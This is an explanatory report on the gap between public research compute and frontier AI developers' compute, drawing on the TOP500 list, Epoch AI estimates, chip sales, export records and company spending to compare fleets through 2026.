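# The gap between public research compute and private frontier compute, forecast to 2030

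## What counts as public research compute and private frontier compute?

Compute is the processing power used to train, study and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are installed by the thousand in data centres. At the start of 2019, governments and universities owned most of the large machines. Companies have since built far larger ones, and the firms that train the most capable models now have much more compute than the academics who study those models or the state bodies that test them.

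The size of the gap depends on what one counts. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) put the companies' lead over universities at more than 1,000 times. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, then the largest known company machine, which is a gap of less than five times. The two figures are compatible because the first concerns universities, while El Capitan belongs to a government weapons laboratory.

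"Private frontier compute" here means the compute that frontier developers use, whether they own or rent it. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). "Public research compute" means compute that a state or university owns or pays for and that researchers can use for AI work. This includes cloud time bought by a science agency but excludes state-owned computers that no AI researcher can use.

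### How the concern arose

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) named the problem the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. They analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence since 2012, when deep learning took off. The divide they described was between large firms and non-elite universities, so it split academia too.

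In 2023 the same two researchers wrote an article in *Science* with Neil Thompson of MIT. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a notice from Thompson's institute, MIT IDE, summarizes the article's main point, that industry increasingly dominates the three main ingredients of modern AI research: computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied the divide's effect on research by looking at the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs made about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) released in 2022, academic institutions produced one on their own.

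Besiroglu and colleagues worried most about scrutiny of AI. Academics can criticise a technology independently and usually publish what they find, while a company that does so may give away trade secrets or hurt its reputation. In a small sample of 94 papers presenting new models, all-industry teams were about 32 percentage points less likely than all-academic teams to release their code. Besiroglu and colleagues granted that much academic research needs little compute, and that companies have their own reasons to look for faults, since a better-understood model makes a better product. But customers and regulators find AI risks hard to judge, so the market may reward safety only weakly.

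### Operations, precision and speed

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. A training run (the computation that produces one model) is measured in total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two quantities are as different as distance and speed, though their abbreviations look similar.

A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. Pilz and colleagues compare this to giving a sum of money down to the cent or as "$15 billion", where the shorter form takes less memory and less work. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons generally need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over many steps. AI can use shorter numbers, and developers mostly trained in 32-bit until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit late in that decade, and have been moving to 8-bit.

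The University of Tübingen's *H100* lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip used for comparison here, as 67 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, about 989 trillion in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Brochures often print double the 16-bit and 8-bit figures, which apply only if the chip can skip many zeros. The H100 is therefore about thirty times faster in 8-bit arithmetic, used for AI, than in 64-bit arithmetic, used for simulation. This ratio varies between chips, so a supercomputer's 64-bit speed is a poor guide to its usefulness for AI unless one also knows which chips it contains.

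The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit for comparing the computing power of different chips. The research institute Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make 2.3 million H100e. For a chip without an 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. This somewhat undercounts older machines. A chip that matched the H100 in 16-bit but had no 8-bit mode would count as half an H100e, even though it could do just as much 16-bit training.

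The unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot when a model is running. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times. Counting in H100e probably understates the advantage of whoever has the newest chips for that kind of work.

### From chips to a training run

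No fleet runs at its peak speed for long, because chips sit idle while data arrives, other chips finish their work or engineers restart failed jobs. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% for large training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and links.

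The total for a run is then:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Take 1,000 H100s that run for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation:

1,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 10^24. The same chips would do half as much at 20% utilisation, and twice as much in 8-bit if utilisation stayed the same.

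Princeton bought 300 H100s in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. They would take 100 days to do this much computation. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That fleet would take 25 minutes, though nobody would use a whole fleet for one job (both times are own calculations, using the same assumptions as above).

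### Stocks, bills and owners

A fleet of chips is a stock, with a size on a given date, but the news mostly covers spending, which is a flow over a year. For instance, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026. That figure doesn't show how many chips are running on a given day, or for whom.

Dividing a company's annual rate of cloud spending at year-end by the price of renting a chip for a year gives an estimate of how many chips it is using at that point. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies this method to Anthropic, which spent about $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024. Its spending grew quickly, reaching a rate of nearly $3.6 billion a year by the end of December. One H100e cost about $1.95 an hour, or $17,000 for a year of 8,760 hours, so the December rate implies 209,000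 H100e. Using the whole year's bill instead would give 146,000 (own calculation), which is 30% too low, and the error would be larger for a company whose spending grew faster.

More chips have also been sold than are in operation, because installation takes time. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

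For this report, use is a better measure of a developer's compute than ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none, because they rent. A table of owners would therefore leave out two of the most important developers. It would also attribute all of Google's chips to Google DeepMind, which probably uses less than half of them, since Google rents many to outside customers and needs others for its own products. The difference between use and ownership may shrink, however. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic now plans data centres of its own.

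### What the chips are doing

Frontier developers use their compute mainly to run experiments that test which methods work, to carry out the final training runs that produce named models, and to run finished models for users (inference).

Final training runs account for a small share of developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, roughly 10% of it on the final runs of released models. They found that the share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP may be higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

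A university that had enough compute for a model's final training run would still lack the compute for the experiments that showed the company how to do it, though it could skip some of them by learning from published work. On the other hand, a university does not have a billion users to serve. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference. Comparing public machines with companies' research compute alone would cut the gap by roughly half. A company's total compute is still a fair measure of its capacity, since it can move many of its chips from serving customers to research when it wants to.

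### Three tiers of public compute

Public research compute is harder to define than private frontier compute because "public" can refer to the users, the owner or the purpose. Most cases fall into one of three tiers.

- **Tier 1: machines open to academics.** These are university clusters and national facilities where researchers can apply for time. Harvard's 384 H100s and the 600 at the University of Texas at Austin belong here. An individual academic gets far less: Stanford HAI gives 1 to 8 GPUs as typical.
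- **Tier 2: government laboratory machines with restricted access.** El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is the largest known example. Its main job is nuclear weapons simulation, and an outside AI researcher cannot simply apply to use it.
- **Tier 3: sovereign AI projects that companies own.** "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for compute investments that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. They made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

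The estimated gap can vary a thousandfold depending on which tier of compute counts as public. The table compares three definitions of public compute with the same private total of 6.1 million H100e, which is the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates for the five frontier developers at the end of 2025.

| Counted as public | H100e | Private compute as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 sample: Harvard, Texas and Princeton purchases | 1,284 | about 4,800 |
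| The same, plus El Capitan from tier 2 | about 45,000 | about 135 |
| The same, plus one year of tier 3 | about 1.3 million | about 5 |

These figures are this report's own calculations, and the range across rows is more informative than any single row. The upper rows include only four machines, so a full inventory would lower both multiples. El Capitan is counted as 22% of Colossus's 200,000 chips. The tier 3 figure is even rougher. It starts with the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, assumes that two thirds of them were sold that year because the world's stock tripled, and takes 15% of the result.

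Adding tier 3 nearly closes the gap on paper but gives researchers very little extra compute. The company that owns a sovereign data centre may rent it to banks, start-ups or even a frontier developer, and in that last case the same chips would be counted on both sides of the comparison. Pilz and colleagues sort machines by owner and would call most such projects private. They classify a company's project as mixed only if a government provided more than 25% of the funding. The definition of public research compute used here gives much the same result, but it is based on access. Tier 1 counts in full, tier 2 counts where researchers can use the machine for AI, and tier 3 counts only for the part that a state pays for and opens to researchers.

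### Ratio, share and time lag

The gap ratio is private frontier compute divided by public research compute at the same date. The gap can also be stated as a share, which gives public compute as a percentage of some total. A share is easy to grasp, but once the public part is small, it changes by little in percentage points. When the ratio doubles from 100 to 200, the public share of the two combined falls only from about 1% to 0.5%. The share also depends on which total is used, since all the world's AI compute is a much larger pool than the compute of five developers.

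A time lag is how many years after the frontier a public researcher reaches the same compute or the same capability. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, which anyone could download, run and alter, performed as well on tests of hacking skill as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A lag in compute can be much longer than this lag in capability, because a researcher can download such a model without having the machines to train it.

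## What do the TOP500 list, chip sales and export records show?

No government or company publishes a count of the chips that public researchers and frontier developers use. Estimates of the gap therefore have to rely on records kept for other purposes, such as a ranking of scientific computers or Nvidia's quarterly accounts. Most of these records cover one side of the gap much better than the other.

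### The TOP500 list

The TOP500 began in 1993 as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim. Its organisers now publish a ranking of the world's fastest computers every June and November. To get a machine onto the list, its owner runs High Performance Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Solving *n* equations takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the machine's speed. For the largest machines, the unit is the exaflop/s, or 10^18 operations per second.

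LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 list at 2.198 exaflop/s. The top ten had not changed since June, and only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). Those 27 systems make up 5.4% of the list (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new systems on the list a year earlier.

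Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low number to AI data centres taking new hardware. That may well be right, but the number would also fall if more owners stopped submitting results, and the list cannot distinguish between the two causes.

Submission to the TOP500 list is voluntary, and some large public machines are missing. According to The Next Platform, China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycott the list. China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States put several Chinese supercomputing organisations under trade restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) said China had several unlisted machines of about an exaflop/s or more. LineShine first appeared on the list at number one.

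Company clusters are missing from the list on a larger scale. Microsoft's Eagle is seventh, and the Italian energy company Eni has two machines in the top ten, but xAI's Colossus is absent. Its 200,000 Nvidia chips would give it a peak 64-bit speed of about 13.4 exaflop/s, nearly five times LineShine's peak of 2.7 (own calculation from the H100's listed speed). At only half that speed on Linpack, it would still easily rank first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies often keep quiet about their machines so that rivals can't judge their position.

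The machines on the list also show how little 64-bit speed reveals about AI use. A second test, HPL-MxP, lets a computer do most of the work in the shorter number formats that AI uses and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives both scores for four of the five fastest machines:

| Machine | Linpack, 64-bit (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP, mixed precision (exaflop/s) | Speed-up |
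|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |

LineShine falls from first to fourth, with less than half El Capitan's speed. It runs entirely on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which lack the dedicated low-precision circuits of AI chips. At the other extreme, a machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank ran 24.4 times as fast in mixed precision as in 64-bit. No single multiplier can convert Linpack scores into AI compute, because the right multiplier differs almost sevenfold between machines.

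The Linpack speed of the top machine grew about 1.45 times a year from 1994 to 2023, according to earlier research cited by Pilz and colleagues. They found that the leading public AI supercomputers grew faster, at 1.9 times a year from 2019 to early 2025. Over five years, these rates give sixfold and 25-fold increases respectively (own calculation), so a forecast of public AI compute based on Linpack history would probably be much too low.

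### A dataset of AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset because no public list of AI machines existed. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus that, when it entered service, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine. They ran automated Google searches for each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the names of clusters from more than 20,000 websites. They added machines from company announcements, the TOP500 and other lists. Two Chinese-language analysts also searched for systems in China. The team then removed planned machines, likely duplicates, systems below the threshold and doubtful cases, which left 470 of the 825 entries.

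In this dataset, the computing power of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the leading public machines by a factor of 1.9. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, also reports that total installed computing power grew by a factor of 2.7 a year for private clusters and 1.8 for public ones. The totals are more useful here because researchers don't all work on the largest machine. At those rates, the ratio of private to public compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year.

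The public share of the dataset's total computing power fell from about 60% in 2019 to between 15% and 20% in 2025, while the private share rose from about 40% to 80%. The small remainder had mixed owners. These shares imply a slower widening of the gap than the growth rates do. Six years of growth by a factor of 2.7 a year for private computing power and 1.8 for public would have multiplied the private-to-public ratio by about 11. The change in shares implies a factor of 6 to 8, or roughly 1.35 to 1.4 a year (own calculations). Such differences are normal when one figure is a fitted trend and the other compares two dates, but this one puts the fitted trend's 1.5 a year at the upper end of what the dataset supports.

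Coverage is a more serious problem. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found about 43% of Meta's H100s, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. They also found less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google doesn't sell and so has little reason to publicise. Governments disclose much more about their machines, and public laboratories that want a place on the TOP500 publish the details themselves.

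Uneven coverage of this kind makes the public share look too high. Suppose the dataset contains half of all public compute but only an eighth of private compute. A measured public share of 20% would then correspond to a true share of about 6%, and overall coverage would be about 15%, in line with the estimate. If coverage was the same in 2019, the true public share would have fallen from about 27% to 6% since then, rather than from 60% to 20% (own calculations; the coverage rates are only an illustration).

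The dataset also undercounts public compute. By March 2025, a machine needed about 2,000 H100e to pass the 1% threshold, which excludes most university clusters, including the Harvard and Texas machines. This probably matters less, because a hundred clusters of 500 H100s each would add 50,000 H100e to the public side, while the companies' missing chips amount to millions of H100e. The true public share in early 2025 was therefore probably well below 20%, but this dataset alone is not enough to estimate how far below.

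### From revenue to chips

A company can keep a data centre secret, but if its shares trade publicly it must report its sales. Epoch AI uses these sales reports to estimate how many AI chips exist. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from computing hardware. It then splits this revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. Finally, it converts the chip counts into H100e.

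In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for instance, Nvidia earned about $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100. Epoch AI estimates the price at $33,000 to $42,000 a chip, which implies sales of 262,000 to 333,000 chips. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is 650,000 to 830,000 H100e (own calculation). The revenue figure is fairly reliable, so most of the uncertainty comes from the price. Buyers negotiate prices in private, and some pay for whole servers rather than only the chips.

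Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above and 15% below his figures. These errors are small compared with the gap between public and private compute, which may be a hundredfold or more.

Estimates for other chipmakers rest on less evidence. Google doesn't publish its TPU numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and a model of what each chip costs to make. It estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI relies mainly on one company disclosure for Amazon's chips and on outside analysts' estimates for Huawei's.

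All these figures count deliveries, often to server assemblers rather than final owners, so they include chips that are not yet in operation.

### From chips to owners

Working out who owns the chips requires further assumptions. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each. For xAI, it instead adds up the capacity of the company's known data centres.

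The compute left after these subtractions goes into a category called "Other", which holds roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute and includes most public research bodies. Epoch AI lists the US national laboratories in this group, along with dozens of small cloud companies and businesses that buy their own chips. It has no breakdown of the group, because Nvidia doesn't report sales to universities or laboratories. Analysts have little reason to estimate those sales, since investors care about orders like Microsoft's and a university's purchase of 300 chips is too small to affect Nvidia's results.

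Because "Other" is a remainder, it also includes any errors in the figures subtracted to calculate it. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated "Other" by around 1 million H100e. That was about 5% of the estimated world total and more than twenty times the size of El Capitan (own calculation). With an error that large, adding or removing every public supercomputer in a medium-sized country would be hard to detect.

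The remainder leaves out some public compute. Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. LineShine uses Chinese CPUs and Aurora uses Intel chips, so two of the world's four fastest listed machines are not included. When a science agency rents cloud time from Microsoft, the chips count as Microsoft's.

Nvidia separately reports its sales for sovereign AI, the government-backed projects that make up 15% of its AI sales, but how many of those chips belong to states is unknown. Governments champion the projects, but local cloud firms that specialise in AI often own them. Epoch AI describes sovereign AI as a marketing term without a clear definition. Nvidia says the customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

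Epoch AI has estimated the compute of the five frontier developers, so for them it is possible to go from who owns compute to who uses it. No comparable estimate exists for public researchers.

### Export licences, customs data and smuggling

Export licences and customs records are difficult to convert into an estimate of how much compute a country has, though in principle they should make one possible. Exporters of advanced American chips need a licence for some destinations, and customs offices record the goods that cross a border and their declared value.

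Counting export licences can overstate how many chips a country has, because licensed chips may not have shipped. The US government licensed exports of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to China, but as of January 2026 none had shipped, according to Epoch AI.

The dollar value of chip shipments can also be a misleading measure of compute. China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts these imports at about 220,000 H100e. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s (own calculation), so an estimate based only on the value of the shipments could overstate their compute by a factor of three. The H20 does better at running models than this comparison suggests, because it has fast memory.

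Customs records also list the country where a shipment arrives, but the chips may not stay there. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment equal to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

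Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached this figure from two directions:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and news reports allege that about 282,000 H100e went missing or were diverted. Epoch AI discounts these for false or exaggerated claims, then scales them up on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light. The result is about 530,000 H100e.
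- **Chips on sale in China.** Journalists found dozens of sellers, and Epoch AI multiplies a likely number of sellers by the volume that each might handle in a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is about 700,000 H100e.

The two results are close, but each depends on a guess that the evidence barely constrains. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if investigators catch 10% of it as they do if investigators catch 80%. Other estimates give only limited support. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e, but he started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank from which Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method.

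Chinese customers had bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia compute through official channels, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If the smuggling estimate is right, China had over two and a half times that much Nvidia compute in total, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 times (own calculations).

This uncertainty also affects estimates of public compute. Nvidia had already recorded the smuggled chips as sales, mostly to smaller firms, so Epoch AI's estimate moves them from "Other" to China. The estimate could be off by several hundred thousand H100e in either direction, and so could the amount left in "Other", which includes national laboratories.

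Trade records also miss chips that never cross a border. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newest large site. The records also don't cover Chinese companies' use of chips rented abroad, which US rules generally allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs checks similar to banks' customer identity checks, because it can't otherwise know how China is using compute.

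Even perfect trade records would not separate public research compute from private compute. Their total for China would combine a university in Beijing with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's "China" category has the same limit because it groups buyers by nationality, and most of them are companies.

### What each source can be used for

Company compute is best estimated from chip sales and cloud spending. Public compute can't be estimated that way, and the most reliable method is to list the machines one by one, with their chips. The TOP500 is a useful starting point for this list if one ignores the ranking.

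| Source | What it counts | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| TOP500 | 64-bit speed of machines whose owners submit a result | Most company clusters, and speed in AI work |
| Pilz and colleagues | AI supercomputers that appear in public sources, by owner | 80% to 90% of capacity, mostly private |
| Epoch AI, chip sales | AI chips delivered, from revenue and prices | Who has the chips, and whether they are running yet |
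| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips held by large companies and by Chinese buyers | Public bodies, which disappear into "Other" |
| Epoch AI, chip users | Compute that five frontier developers use | Everyone else, including all public researchers |
| Export licences and customs data | Permissions, and goods that cross a border | Smuggled, rented and home-made chips, and the final user |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China illegally | The share of smuggling that nobody detects |

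## How much compute do the leading AI companies use?

The private total of 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the five frontier developers, which are based on power figures, cloud bills and chip purchases. The table gives the median estimates in millions of H100e. The growth rates and totals are this report's calculations.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
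|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 3.0 times |
| Sum of medians | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 4.2 times |

If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the true total probably lies between about 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e. If all five were too low or all too high, the range would be 4.3 to 8.8 million (own calculations). The errors are probably not fully independent, because several estimates use the same assumption about how long chips take to install.

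The companies' ranking by compute is less certain than their total. OpenAI's interval lies entirely inside DeepMind's, so DeepMind may well have had more compute.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over several years. Its year-end totals were 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI converts the last of these into chips in three steps:

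1. Decide what the 1.9 GW covers. A data centre needs power for cooling as well as computing, but technology companies usually quote the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI gives that reading a 90% chance. With small allowances for rounding and error, it arrives at 1,950 megawatts (MW).
2. Work out how much compute a megawatt supports. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, which comes to about 1,210 H100e per megawatt.
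3. Estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia had recently been selling. This gives about three chips of the H100's generation for every two newer ones, or 945 H100e per megawatt.

Multiplying 1,950 by 945 gives 1.84 million H100e (own calculation). Epoch AI's full model also includes some older chips and runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e.

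The newer chips are also why OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of the two years while its power supply roughly tripled.

The first step is the most likely source of error. If the 1.9 GW covers whole data centres, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e. That is unlikely given its spending on cloud compute, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing its rate of spending at the end of 2025 by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the power-based estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies about 506,000 H100e and power about 384,000.

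Neither method covers the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the estimates by up to 25%, but OpenAI doesn't control these chips and can't move them to research.

For Anthropic's capacity, Epoch AI had to rely on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put the figure at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, but known data centres suggest the figure is about right. Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had around 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi probably gave Anthropic another 200,000 H100e, and the company also rented many Nvidia and Google chips.

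Anthropic's spending matches the memo's power figures less closely. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power in the memo was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its parent company, SpaceX, has disclosed its chip counts. The two Colossus sites near Memphis had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented compute, for a total of about 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, but the difference doesn't matter here.

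### Why the DeepMind and Meta figures are weaker

Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, and their purchases are fairly well known. It is harder to estimate how many of those chips their AI laboratories get.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.42 million were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI attributes 35% of that half to DeepMind, because it includes businesses' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Google keeps the other half for itself, and DeepMind competes for it with search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI attributes 57% of this half to DeepMind. DeepMind's total is therefore 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

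The 35% and 57% are largely guesses. Google's accounts provide some support. In 2025, Google spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research, close to OpenAI's entire research and development (R&D) budget of $19 billion. But the line also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training work alone used 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with the even split Google described, because it would leave little compute for Google's other internal uses.

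Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e running, and that Meta Superintelligence Labs had 52% of it plus about 91,000 H100e of rented compute. Meta mostly uses the rest of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems earn Meta a lot of money, and in early 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Later in 2025 it began spending heavily on frontier AI and promised its researchers "industry-leading levels of compute". The lab's share of Meta's own compute could be anywhere from a third to four fifths.

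Growth rates for these two companies are even less reliable, because Epoch AI had almost no evidence about how they divided their chips in 2024. The evidence that the five companies' combined compute grew fourfold therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Those three companies' combined compute grew from about 0.8 million to 3.5 million H100e in 2025, a factor of 4.4 (own calculation). The world's stock of AI chips tripled in the same year.

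### Spending and capacity in 2026

The companies' spending shows that their compute has kept growing since then. OpenAI expected a compute bill of $50 billion for 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that over the long run OpenAI's compute spending triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples.

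| Period | OpenAI's compute spending | Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no figure here | $0.4 billion |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion (planned, full year) | $18.8 billion (January to September) |

Anthropic's 2026 figures come from the documents it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its initial public offering. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. The third-quarter bill was $9.9 billion, up from $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026), an AI-written brief on a Chinese financial site.

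Part of this increase reflects higher prices. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which cost more. In a recent deal, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour (own calculation), more than twice the $1.95 that Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in 2024.

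Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for 2.3 million H100e at $1.95 an hour, but only 1 million at $4.50, which is less than the company already had in December 2025 (own calculations). The true number is probably closer to 2.3 million, because Anthropic still has older, cheaper contracts. Its filings don't settle the question. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call the filings the first largely audited view of a leading AI company's finances, but point out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

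The filings are more useful on power. According to 金融界, Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 GW by the end of 2026, two and a half times the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo. At the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 3.5 GW would run about 3 million H100e. If all the added chips were as efficient as the GB200, it would run about 3.7 million (own calculations). Both estimates assume that the 3.5 GW powers only computing equipment, and would be lower if it also covers cooling. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would each reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, so by its own figures Anthropic may be growing more slowly than some analysts expected.

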